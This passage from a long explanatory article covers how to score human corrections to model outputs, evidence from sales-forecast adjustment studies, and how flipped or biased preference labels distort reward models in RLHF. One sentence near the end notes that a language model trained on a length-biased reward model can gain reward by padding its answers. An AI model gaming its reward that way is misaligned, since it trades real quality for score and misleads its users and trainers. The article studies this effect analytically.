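
| | Needed to go up | Needed to go down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person moved it up | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Person moved it down | 10 | 10 | 20 |
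| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

This person was right 80 times, a direction accuracy of 80%. Chance alone would give 68%, so the person gained 12 of the 32 points that were available above chance:

(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

This chance-corrected score is 1 for perfect direction and 0 for corrections unrelated to the needed changes. It is the unweighted form of Cohen's kappa. Someone who raised all 100 outputs would also have a direction accuracy of 80%, but their chance rate would be 80% too, so their corrected score would be 0.

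The rows of the table are worth scoring separately. Of the 80 outputs that the person raised, 87.5% needed raising, only slightly more than the 80% among all outputs. Of the 20 that the person lowered, 50% needed lowering, compared with 20% among all outputs, so the downward corrections carried a good deal of information.

With few corrections, a person may beat the chance rate by luck. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, derived a test for this, which they first applied to surveys in which British manufacturers had predicted price changes. It assumes no particular distribution for the sizes of the changes. The documentation of statsmodels, a statistics library for the programming language Python, gives the two-direction version. With *P* for the observed direction accuracy and *n* for the number of corrections:

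z = (P − P*) / √(V − W)

V = P*(1 − P*) / n

W = [(2u − 1)² c(1 − c) + (2c − 1)² u(1 − u)] / n

*V* is the variance the score would have if the chance rate were known in advance. *W* adjusts for estimating that rate from the same corrections. If the person has no skill and *n* is large, *z* follows a standard normal distribution, so values above about 2 or below about −2 are rare.

For the 100 corrections in the table, *V* is about 0.0022 and *W* about 0.0012. The square root of the difference is 0.032, so *z* is 0.12 / 0.032 = 3.75. Luck alone would produce a result at least this far from chance, in either direction, less than once in 5,000 times. With only 25 corrections and the same percentages, *z* falls to about 1.9, and luck alone would produce a result at least that far from chance about 6% of the time. If an evaluator wants to know only whether the person beats chance, a one-sided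 test halves that figure to 3%.

The test can't assess someone who moves every output in the same direction. If all the corrections are upward, *V* and *W* are equal and the formula divides by zero. This is reasonable, because that person's accuracy depends entirely on how many outputs were too low.

The statsmodels function counts values above 0 as upward and all others, including 0, as downward. It would therefore count an output that the person left alone as a downward correction, and an output that was already right as one that needed lowering. The evaluator should remove both kinds of output before running the test.

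Alternatively, "no change" can count as a third direction. Pesaran and Timmermann's test also works with more than two categories, and they used a three-way version on French manufacturers' demand. For human feedback, a three-way test would give people credit for leaving correct outputs alone. The better-known chi-squared test of independence can analyse the same tables. With two directions it gives the same answer, since its statistic is *z* squared. With more categories, Pesaran and Timmermann write, it is generally more conservative, so it is less likely to detect real skill.

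The calculation treats each correction as separate evidence. If a person misreads one instruction and then moves a batch of fifty outputs the wrong way, those corrections are closer to one mistake than to fifty, and the test will overstate how much the evaluator has learned.

### The gain in squared error

Direction accuracy gives a one-point correction as much weight as a fifty-point one. To find out how much good a person's corrections did, an evaluator can compare the squared error before and after each of them:

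Gain = R² − (R − F)² = 2FR − F²

The first term, 2*FR*, is positive if the correction went in the right direction and negative if it went in the wrong one. The second term, *F*², is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, regardless of direction. If the correction went in the wrong direction, both terms lower the score. If it went in the right direction, the first term outweighs the penalty only when the needed change was more than half as large as the correction, that is, when β is below 2.

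For the forecast raised from 600 to 650 with sales of 580, the gain is 2 × 50 × (−20) − 50² = −4,500. This matches the 4,500 rise in squared error, from 20² = 400 to 70² = 4,900.

The gain is defined even when *R* is 0, unlike β. In that case it equals −*F*², so changing a correct 600 to 601 gives a gain of −1, and changing it to 900 gives −90,000. The gain depends on the units, so gains on essay grades and on sales forecasts can't be added together. Dividing each task's total gain by its total squared error before correction gives a share that can be compared between tasks. For a single correction, that share is 2β − β².

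### Finding the best rescaling factor

If a person habitually goes too far, it may help to shrink all of that person's corrections by the same proportion. Multiplying each correction by a rescaling factor λ changes the total gain to:

Total gain = 2λΣFR − λ²ΣF²

Here Σ means the sum over all of the person's corrections. As λ rises from 0, the first term grows steadily and the second grows with the square of λ. If ΣFR is positive, the total therefore rises to a peak and then falls. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

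λ = ΣFR / ΣF²

This is also the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin when the needed changes are plotted against the corrections. The largest possible gain is (ΣFR)² / ΣF². Dividing that by ΣR², the squared error before any correction, gives the share of the error that rescaling can remove.

For a single correction, the best λ is 1/β. Petropoulos and colleagues reach the same result by asking how to weight a person's forecast against the model's. If someone makes 0.4 of a needed increase, the perfect combination is 2.5 times the person's forecast minus 1.5 times the model's. With a model baseline of 100, a person's forecast of 104 and a reference of 110, this gives 260 − 150 = 110.

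Two raters who correct the same five outputs show what rescaling can and can't do:

| Needed change | Rater A's correction | A's β | Rater B's correction | B's β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +20 | 2 | +10 | 1 |
| −10 | −20 | 2 | −10 | 1 |
| +20 | +40 | 2 | +20 | 1 |
| −20 | −40 | 2 | +20 | −1 |
| +10 | +20 | 2 | −20 | −2 |

Without any correction, the errors are 10, 10, 20, 20 and 10, an average of 14. Rater A overshoots every time and leaves errors of the same sizes, so the average is still 14. Rater B gets three outputs exactly right but leaves errors of 40 and 30 on the other two, so the average is again 14. By mean absolute error, neither rater improved the outputs.

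Rater A's direction accuracy is 5 out of 5. ΣFR is 2,200 and ΣF² is 4,400, so the best λ is 0.5. Halving the corrections gives +10, −10, +20, −20 and +10, which removes all the error.

Rater B's direction accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 60%. This is barely above the chance rate of 52%, since three of the five needed changes and three of B's five corrections are upward. ΣFR is 100 + 100 + 400 − 400 − 200 = 0, so the best λ is 0, meaning the outputs are most accurate when B's corrections are ignored.

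| λ | A: mean absolute error | A: mean squared error | B: mean absolute error | B: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as given) | 14 | 220 | 14 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 290 |
| 0 (ignored) | 14 | 220 | 14 | 220 |

B's mean absolute error stays at 14 however far the evaluator shrinks the corrections, because shrinking them reduces the total error on the last two outputs by as much as it increases the total error on the first three. The squared error falls because B's two mistakes are large, but it never drops below 220, the squared error of the model's own outputs.

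B's median β is 1, the same as a perfect rater's, because the three exact corrections outnumber the two in the wrong direction. The median doesn't reflect those two mistakes, so it can't replace direction accuracy. A clearer report would give direction accuracy for all corrections and the median β for only those in the right direction, which would be 2 for A and 1 for B. On those figures, A's corrections need to be smaller, while B needs help choosing the direction.

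Multiplication can correct a consistent error in size but not an occasional error in direction, which explains the difference between the raters. If β is the same every time, multiplying by 1/β makes every correction exact. But a positive λ never changes the sign of a correction, so shrinking one that points the wrong way only limits the damage. A negative λ would reverse B's two mistakes, but also the three corrections that were right. To reverse only the mistakes, the evaluator would need to know which corrections were wrong, and that requires the reference answers that the rater was supposed to help supply.

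The exception is someone who is wrong nearly every time, perhaps because they read the rating scale backwards. Their λ will be negative, and reversing all their corrections could recover good information. However, a slightly negative λ from a few corrections is more likely to be bad luck, so it is safer to treat it as 0.

Even when every correction goes in the right direction, rescaling removes all the error only if the corrections are all too large or too small by the same factor. Suppose two outputs each need +10, and a person gives +20 on one and +5 on the other. Shrinking the first correction also shrinks the second, which was already too small. The best λ is about 0.59, which removes about 74% of the original squared error.

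### Rescaling with real corrections

Real overshoots are less regular than Rater A's. Trapero, Fildes and Davydenko (2009), in *Non-Linear Identification of Judgmental Forecasts Effects at SKU-Level*, estimated how much weight to give staff adjustments at a manufacturer of household products. After dropping products that had short histories or months without sales, they had 2,882 forecasts for 91 products. Staff had adjusted 1,850 of those forecasts. Their regression predicted actual sales from the model's forecast and the adjustment, and it gave downward adjustments a weight of 0.81 and upward ones a weight of 0.39. These weights are close to rescaling factors, although the regression also changed the weight on the model's forecast by a few percent. A single λ for both directions would have shrunk the downward adjustments too much and the upward ones too little.

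The researchers then tested several methods on the most recent 20% of the data, which they had not used for fitting. One of them was a rule of thumb from Blattberg and Hoch's work in 1990, which averages the model's forecast with the person's. For adjustments this means a λ of 0.5, the right factor for someone who, like Rater A, always goes twice as far as necessary. The table shows the mean absolute error, measured in standard deviations of each product's sales:

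| | Model's forecast | Adjusted by staff | Adjustments halved | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward adjustments | 0.929 | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.737 |
| Downward adjustments | 0.747 | 0.459 | 0.560 | 0.456 |

Halving slightly improved upward adjustments but clearly made downward ones worse. The fitted weights were barely better than leaving the downward adjustments unchanged, and slightly worse than leaving the upward ones unchanged. This may be partly because the regression minimised squared error, while the table shows absolute error. The weights did reduce the spread of the errors on upward adjustments from 0.823 to 0.672, so they probably prevented some of the worst mistakes. But a factor that fits past corrections may do little for later ones, so an evaluator should test it on corrections that were not used to estimate it.

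The best method in this test varied the weight on upward adjustments with their size. On Trapero and colleagues' fitted curve, an upward adjustment of one standard deviation should be scaled to about 92% of its original size, and one of five standard deviations to only about 27%. The method's errors were 0.698 for upward adjustments and 0.455 for downward ones.

Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, predicted the error left after an adjustment from the size of the adjustment. A straight-line fit came very close to the halving rule, but the true relationship was curved. Correcting for the curve removed roughly 10% of the remaining error on data held back from the fitting. Both analyses used the same company's forecasts, so this is not independent confirmation, but it suggests how much rescaling can achieve when people's overshoots vary and some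 of their corrections go the wrong way.

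## What the scores show about sales forecasters

The most detailed scores of people's corrections come from Fildes and Goodwin's study of a retailer and three manufacturers. The study covers more than 60,000 forecasts, but most came from the retailer, whose staff were often estimating stock levels. The evidence on forecasting skill comes mainly from 7,405 adjustments that the manufacturers' staff made to monthly forecasts.

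### Wrong-way corrections did the most harm

In their working paper on the same companies, Fildes and colleagues sorted these adjustments by type and measured how much each type changed the average percentage error. A plus sign means the adjusted forecast was less accurate than the model's.

| | Share of upward adjustments | Change in error (points) | Share of downward adjustments | Change in error (points) |
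|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undershoot | 33.6% | −16 | 46.5% | −47 |
| Overshoot | 32.0% | +8 | 25.2% | −15 |
| Wrong-way | 34.4% | +44 | 28.3% | +11 |

Upward adjustments were in the right direction 66% of the time and downward ones 72%. The needed changes were split almost evenly between up and down, so chance would have given about 50%. The chance-corrected direction score is therefore about 0.37. The forecasters clearly had useful knowledge that was missing from the model, but they were wrong about direction in nearly a third of cases.

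Multiplying each type's share by its change in error gives its contribution to the average error. Among upward adjustments, the wrong-way ones added about 15 points and the overshoots added less than 3, while the undershoots removed about 5. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that eliminating half of the wrong-way upward adjustments would have improved accuracy by 7 percentage points. This estimate measures how much those mistakes hurt accuracy, but it doesn't offer a way to prevent them, since nobody can tell in advance which adjustments will go the wrong way.

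The percentages exaggerate the difference between upward and downward adjustments. Each error is a percentage of actual sales, and an upward adjustment is in the wrong direction only when sales are below the model's forecast, so an error of the same number of units becomes a larger percentage. Upward adjustments were also bigger, with a median of 20% of the model's forecast against 14% for downward ones. But the difference is not just a product of the arithmetic, because Davydenko and Fildes's measure, which does not divide by sales, also showed upward adjustments helping much less than downward ones.

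Fildes and Goodwin also calculate that the manufacturers' staff would have improved accuracy by over 20 points, instead of 3.6, if upward adjustments had been banned. The larger figure appears to be an average over the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all 7,405 adjustments, as the 3.6 is, the gain would be about 9 points. A ban would also have made the typical forecast worse, because upward adjustments reduced the median error from 20.2% to 17.6%. They raised the average error because a minority of them were very wrong.

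Fildes and Goodwin's main explanation is optimism. Someone estimating the effect of a sales promotion may share the enthusiasm of colleagues in marketing. About 66% of the raised forecasts ended up above actual sales, compared with 46% of the lowered ones, so the staff were much more realistic when they expected bad news. But some of the excess may have been deliberate, since one manufacturer preferred to forecast too high, according to the working paper.

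Of the upward adjustments made after a wrong-way adjustment, 43.3% were also wrong-way, a higher rate than for upward adjustments in general. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the forecasters were right about a promotion but wrong about its timing. If they had been, the expected rise in sales would have arrived by the following adjustment, which should then rarely have been wrong-way.

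Results from a multinational drug company were worse. Petropoulos and colleagues scored 18,192 adjustments to monthly sales forecasts for 774 products between 2004 and 2006. The managers changed 98% of the forecasts. Only 49% of their adjustments improved accuracy, and 25.4% more than doubled the error. On average, the adjusted forecasts were 2.1% less accurate than the model's.

About 37% of the drug company's adjustments went in the wrong direction, and these made up nearly two thirds of the big losses. The rest were overshoots of more than three times the needed change. So at both the manufacturers and the drug company, people did more harm by misjudging direction than by overshooting.

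Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) found a similar pattern in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them all in the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products, although results varied between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones.

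### Whether large corrections reflect better information

At the three manufacturers, larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more than smaller ones. They were also more often in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues divided the adjustments at the median size, measured as a percentage of the model's forecast, and found these direction accuracies:

| | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
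| Upward adjustments | 55% | 74% |
| Downward adjustments | 63% | 79% |

Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that forecasters usually make a large adjustment only with good reason, such as reliable news of a coming event, because senior managers may notice if it goes badly. Small adjustments may be a cautious response to doubtful information, or just a way for forecasters to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early on and accept later ones unchanged when they get tired.

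Small adjustments would have lower direction accuracy than large ones even if the information behind them were just as good. Suppose that sales vary randomly around their expected level with a standard deviation of 20%. One forecaster correctly expects demand to be 5% above the model's forecast, and another correctly expects it to be 20% above. Sales will still fall below the model's forecast about 40% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second, so the first forecaster would score about 60% and the second 84%, although both were exactly right about expected demand. A score of 55% on small upward adjustments is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters were guessing.

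A large adjustment can also be in the right direction but much too large. At the manufacturers, the tendency to forecast too high grew with the size of the adjustment. Trapero and colleagues' curve, which shrinks the largest upward adjustments the most, fits this pattern. At the drug company, the largest quarter of adjustments made forecasts 7% less accurate than the model's, while the smaller half made almost no difference. A large adjustment may therefore justify more trust in its direction, but not in its size.

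The 2025 pooled analysis gives further reason to doubt that forecasters act on good private information. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. The forecasters seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly predictive of future sales.

The manufacturers' data do not support a blanket ban on small adjustments, although avoiding them is a common recommendation, made for example in *Judgmental adjustments*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smallest half of adjustments in a test on recent data, the average error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward adjustments and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. Many small adjustments were undershoots, which always help a little. A ban might still be worthwhile if the time people spend on these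 adjustments is worth more than the accuracy they add.

### Repeating a bad correction

A forecaster finds out within weeks how an adjustment turned out, which should make it easy to learn from mistakes. Petropoulos and colleagues tested this by examining what managers did in the month after a big loss. They expected managers to overreact, for example by cutting a product's forecast sharply after setting the previous one too high.

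When a raised forecast turned out much too high, managers were more likely to raise the next one as well, even though the error suggested going lower. In the researchers' regression, the chance that a small adjustment went in the direction suggested by the last error was about 50% in ordinary months and 30% after a big loss. For the largest quarter of adjustments, the chance fell from about 42% to 24%.

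After a big loss, the next adjustment to the same product was another big loss 33% of the time, compared with 23% after any other result. On average, adjustments made after a big loss left forecasts 14.2% less accurate than the model's, while other adjustments made them 1.7% more accurate.

Petropoulos and colleagues checked several possible reasons for this:

- **The cost of running out.** A shortage of a drug is more serious than a surplus, which gives managers a reason to forecast high. But they lowered forecasts in about 42% of cases, and the pattern was the same after downward adjustments that went badly. A constant fear of shortages should also produce steady, moderate increases, not occasional very large ones.
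- **The gambler's fallacy.** Managers might have expected an unusual month to "balance out" in the next one. The model's errors should then have been especially large just before a big loss. They were slightly smaller than usual, at 1.23 on a standardised scale against an average of 1.31.
- **A delayed event.** Managers might have kept adjusting for something real that was late to arrive. The model should then have made a large error when the event finally happened, but its average error after two big losses in a row was only 1.11.

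The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that managers made bold adjustments based on unreliable or misread information and stuck to them when the results were bad. They reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. The data don't record what the managers knew or why they made each adjustment.

Habit might explain much of the finding about direction. A big loss always leaves an error in the opposite direction to the adjustment, because a forecast raised much too far ends up too high. A manager who raised the same product's forecast every month regardless of results would appear to go against the last error after every big loss. This explanation is close to the researchers' view that managers were ignoring feedback, but it means the loss may not have changed anyone's behaviour.

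Big losses may also cluster because of how β works. Doubling a small error is easier than doubling a large one, so big losses are more likely for products that the model forecasts well. If the model is consistently good at forecasting certain products, their big losses will cluster even if managers treat every product alike. The model's below-average errors around big losses fit this explanation too.

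Laboratory evidence suggests that people can persist with harmful adjustments even when they know the results. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants kept making unnecessary adjustments although a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. But feedback can help. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, Legerstee and Franses found in 2014 that experts forecast more accurately after receiving explicit feedback on their performance.

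### Whether shrinking corrections helps

If people cannot easily change their habits, a company can correct their adjustments afterwards. The simplest method is Blattberg and Hoch's averaging rule, which halves every adjustment. They intended it for two independent forecasts, whose errors would partly cancel out. When the manager has already seen the model's forecast, the rule only reduces the size of the adjustment.

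Halving reduces the damage from wrong-way corrections and large overshoots, but it also throws away half the benefit of every undershoot. Whether it helps depends on the mix. Fildes and colleagues tested it on roughly the last fifth of each company's data, along with a regression that used the earlier data to find the best weights for the model's forecast and the adjustment. These are the manufacturers' percentage errors:

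| | Upward: mean | Upward: median | Downward: mean | Downward: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 32.3 | 21.0 | 52.6 | 19.2 |
| Adjusted by staff | 42.5 | 21.7 | 29.8 | 18.3 |
| Adjustments halved | 38.1 | 18.1 | 49.3 | 16.9 |
| Fitted weights | 32.9 | 18.9 | 28.6 | 18.4 |

Halving the upward adjustments improved both the median and the mean error. For downward adjustments, halving improved the median slightly, mostly because of one company, but made the mean much worse. That mean error, 49.3%, is probably too high. On the same forecasts, halving can't produce a mean error above the midpoint between the model's and the staff's, which is 41.2% here. The researchers may have left out different extreme cases for different methods.

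The fitted weights were safer because they removed nearly all the average harm from upward adjustments. Downward adjustments stayed about as accurate as before, since staff had already weighted them almost perfectly. Even with the fitted weights, upward adjustments were no better than the model's forecast in mean accuracy, though they improved median accuracy.

Petropoulos and colleagues halved only the adjustments that followed a big loss. The forecasts with these adjustments had been 14.2% less accurate than the model's. Ignoring the adjustments would have matched the model's accuracy, but halving them made the forecasts 3.5% more accurate than the model's, so the managers' adjustments still contained useful information even where they looked least reliable. Halving improved almost two thirds of these adjustments. They made up a quarter of the data, and halving them alone moved the overall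 accuracy from 2.1% worse than the model's to 1.9% better.

The halving rule needed no fitting, which makes this result more credible. But the researchers tested it on the same data in which they had found that adjustments after big losses were especially bad, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere. They also considered advising managers not to adjust after a big loss. They estimated that this option would do 7.7% worse than the model on average, but they simply assumed that half the adjustments would not have happened.

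More recent work also supports correcting people's forecasts statistically. In the pooled analysis of six studies, a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) tested Human-Guided Learning, a method that repeatedly reweights human judgments and model predictions as it trains. It was more accurate than ordinary adjustment, statistical correction of human forecasts or simple averaging.

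Such corrections could change the behaviour they are meant to correct. Fildes and colleagues warn that forecasters may make less effort if they know software will alter their figures, or may exaggerate their adjustments to cancel out the shrinking. A forecaster who wants to add 50 units and expects the company to halve the change can enter 100. Training may also change people's biases, and a factor estimated from old adjustments would then be wrong.

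### How people adjust forecasts from AI systems

Most of this evidence concerns older statistical methods, and people may treat AI forecasts differently. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and a field study of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one.

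In the laboratory, telling people that a forecast came from AI had no significant effect on its own. At the retailer, staff made significantly larger adjustments to the AI system's forecasts than to the older model's. In both settings, people reacted more strongly to poor performance when they believed the forecasts came from AI. McKinley and colleagues suggest that people expect more of AI, so they are more disappointed when it does badly. Staff also made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved.

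The laboratory and retailer results may differ because the retailer changed systems. The retailer did not randomly assign staff to the two kinds of forecast, and people may adjust forecasts from any new system more until they get used to it. The researchers controlled the label in the experiments, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of the word "AI", but the field data better show what happens when a company adopts such a system.

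In the Greek grading experiment, by contrast, teachers corrected an overly harsh grade less well when they thought it came from AI. The teachers saw only one grade, so they had no past performance by which to judge the grader. Planners who repeatedly see a system's errors may become less willing to defer to it.

A larger adjustment can be better, however. If an AI system forecasts 500 units and sales are 800, a planner who adds 200 does better than one who adds 50. According to McKinley and colleagues, staff tended to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low, which suggests they often had the direction right. Telling whether their stronger reaction to AI errors was an overreaction would require comparing each adjustment with the change needed.

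### What carries over to feedback on AI systems

The scoring method and the advice to score upward and downward changes separately both apply directly to other numerical corrections, such as changed essay grades. The error rates don't, because optimism about sales has no obvious equivalent in essay grading, and an essay's agreed grade does not depend on luck as sales do.

Forecasters also see actual sales every month, yet those at the drug company still repeated their mistakes. People who rate AI responses may never learn whether they were right, so they seem unlikely to correct their own habits more reliably than the forecasters did, although none of these studies tested this.

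Forecasters can usually leave a forecast alone when they have nothing to add, which is part of why a large adjustment might signal good information. But when a rater must give a verdict on every item, a strong verdict may reflect the rater's style or the instructions as much as any special knowledge.

Text is the hardest case because, unlike a forecast, an edit has several dimensions, and there is no clear way to halve it. The average of 600 and 650 is 625, but a model's paragraph and an editor's rewrite have no midpoint. A developer could shrink the scores that people give to text, but not the text itself. A preference label has no size, so it can only be wrong in direction.

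## Preference labels that point the wrong way

A rater who chooses response B when they should have chosen A has made the equivalent of a wrong-way correction. The flip rate (ε) is the probability that a label records the opposite of the true preference. It is hard to measure because a dataset doesn't include the true preferences to compare the labels with.

### Estimating the flip rate

The direct method, as with an imperfect reference, is to check a sample against better-qualified raters. A cheaper one uses two ordinary raters who label the same pairs. If each flips labels independently at rate ε, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. With *M* for the share of pairs on which they agree:

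M = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Solving for ε, on the assumption that it is below one half:

ε = (1 − √(2M − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 80% therefore implies a flip rate of about 11%, not 20%, because two raters disagree when just one of them is wrong. Such agreement is high for this kind of data. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data with language models, found that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, above the 60% to 75% it gives for comparison. By the same formula, agreement of 60% to 75% implies flip rates of 28% to 15%.

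This calculation can't always be done from published agreement figures. Wang and colleagues calculated weighted agreement scores for HelpSteer3-Preference after filtering the ratings, and the scores range from 0.857 on multilingual pairs to 0.897 on coding pairs. The ratings for some pairs still averaged zero, and they left those pairs out of reward model training.

The estimated share of flipped labels also depends on how far the evaluator trusts the second rater. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. The workers flipped about 37% of labels if the researchers were always right, but each group flipped about 25% if both were equally fallible.

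Published noise rates differ widely. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected rates from earlier work and concluded that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy, meaning that they disagree with a reference such as an expert's choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise at 5% to 20%. The gap may partly reflect the difference between how often raters disagree and how often each rater flips a label. Two raters who each independently flip 20% of labels disagree 32% of the time, so a flip rate in the lower range can produce a disagreement rate in the higher one.

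### Why raters disagree

The formula treats every disagreement as a mistake and assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Neither is generally true.

| Cause | What happens when more people label the pair | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The majority settles on the right answer | The minority's |
| Close call | The vote stays nearly even | None |
| Different values | The vote splits by taste or outlook | None |
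| Shared bias | The majority settles on the wrong answer | The majority's |

Carelessness seems to explain little of the disagreement between annotators. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of choices between chatbot replies. Among the pairs on which annotators disagreed, it attributed 37% to different thresholds for what counts as good enough, 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and only 2% to clear mislabelling. Clear mislabelling may be more common in the rest of the dataset, because careful annotators would usually agree that an obvious mistake was a mistake.

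In one example, a user asks what else to see in San Diego. One reply suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests shopping and craft beer. Nobody can tell which preference label would be wrong without knowing the user.

The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for close calls. If 60% of people would choose A over B, 40% of the labels should favour B, and treating those labels as flipped would make the preference look stronger than it is. Some pairs have no meaningful direction. When annotators agreed that both replies were bad, Yeh and colleagues most often found harmful suggestions in both (39%) or false or irrelevant material in both (36%). A rater who has to choose between two such replies may pick almost at random, so Yeh and colleagues recommend offering a "both are bad" option.

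Differences in taste can be large and consistent. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired responses, then measured which of these predicted people's choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, most annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Preferences also conflict between datasets. Jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and less likely to win in HH-RLHF, so a developer who combines the two gives the reward model opposite labels for the same feature.

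Shared bias is the hardest cause to detect because raters who share a bias agree with each other. Raters in many datasets favour longer answers, so Movva and colleagues adjusted for word count throughout. After that adjustment, annotators in Community Alignment still favoured optimistic answers that left out criticism, by 12 percentage points. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots, favoured headings, lists and bold text by 19 points and voted against refusals by 31 points, often choosing unsafe content instead. Calling any of these preferences a bias requires an outside reference, because some may be reasonable. Headings, for example, can make an answer easier to use.

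### What random flips do to the reward gap

Suppose that every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, whatever the two responses contain. Let *P* be the true probability that a rater prefers A. A label can favour A because the rater preferred A and the label is correct, or because the rater preferred B and the label is flipped:

Observed probability = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the direction:

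Observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

When ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so most labels still favour the right response. At exactly one half, the two responses in each pair are equally likely to be labelled as preferred.

However, the majority becomes smaller, and the reward model fits a smaller reward gap to it. With ε = 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap that fits a probability *p* is ln(p / (1 − p)), so random errors in the direction of labels shrink the fitted gap from 2.20 to 1.05.

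| True probability | Observed at ε = 0.2 | True gap | Fitted gap | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Large gaps shrink the most. At this flip rate, the observed probability can't exceed 0.8, so the fitted gap can't exceed ln 4 (about 1.39), however much better one response is. A single rescaling factor therefore can't restore the original gaps.

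The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with one another. Suppose A beats B with a probability of 0.9, and B beats C with the same probability. The true gap is about 2.20 for each pair, so the gap between A and C is about 4.4. With a fifth of labels flipped, the A–B and B–C labels each imply a gap of 1.05, which adds up to about 2.09, but the A–C labels imply only 1.34. No set of three scores fits all these labels, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

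Flipped labels also make it harder to tell from limited data which response is better. For close comparisons, a developer with a flip rate of ε needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to be as sure as it would be without flips. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

Gao and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true preferences to control how many labels were wrong. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries or chatbot replies, and they labelled the pairs with error rates from 5% to 50%. They trained the small model on these labels with DPO, then counted how often its new responses scored higher than those it gave before DPO. Raising the error rate by 10 points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was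 above 40%. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model's responses scored higher more than half the time.

They also found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise they tested. In one, every label was equally likely to flip, and in the other two, flips were more common in close comparisons. But none of the three linked errors to a particular feature, such as length, and errors of that kind do make a difference.

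### When errors follow a feature of the response

Take 100 pairs, each with a long answer and a short one. The short answer is better in 60 of them. Suppose raters get 20 labels wrong, either at random or because they sometimes choose the long answer when the short one is better. A reward model that can see only length would learn the following:

| | Labels for the short answer | Labels for the long answer | Fitted gap, short minus long |
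|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60 | 40 | +0.41 |
| 20 random errors | 56 | 44 | +0.24 |
| 20 errors favouring length | 40 | 60 | −0.41 |

The flip rate is 20% in both lower rows, but random errors leave the short answer ahead, while errors that favour length reverse the order. Collecting 100,000 pairs from the same raters would not change these proportions, so the reward model would still learn the wrong order, with less statistical uncertainty.

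*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a general formula with two flip rates. Here, let *P* be the probability that the long answer is better, ε₁ the flip rate when it is better, and ε₂ the flip rate when the short answer is:

Observed probability for the long answer = (1 − ε₁)P + ε₂(1 − P)

In the example, *P* is 0.4, ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is one third, since raters flipped 20 of the 60 labels that should have favoured the short answer. The result is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the two rates are equal, the formula becomes the one for random flips.

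A real reward model also responds to content, so it can still score an excellent short answer above a poor long one. But when two answers are similar in quality, it will tend to score the longer one higher, and a language model trained on its scores can gain reward by padding its answers.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with some labels flipped, either at random or by length so that shorter replies appeared better. The table shows how often the trained model favoured the right response in test pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels.

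| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random flips | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, flips by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random flips | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO, flips by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

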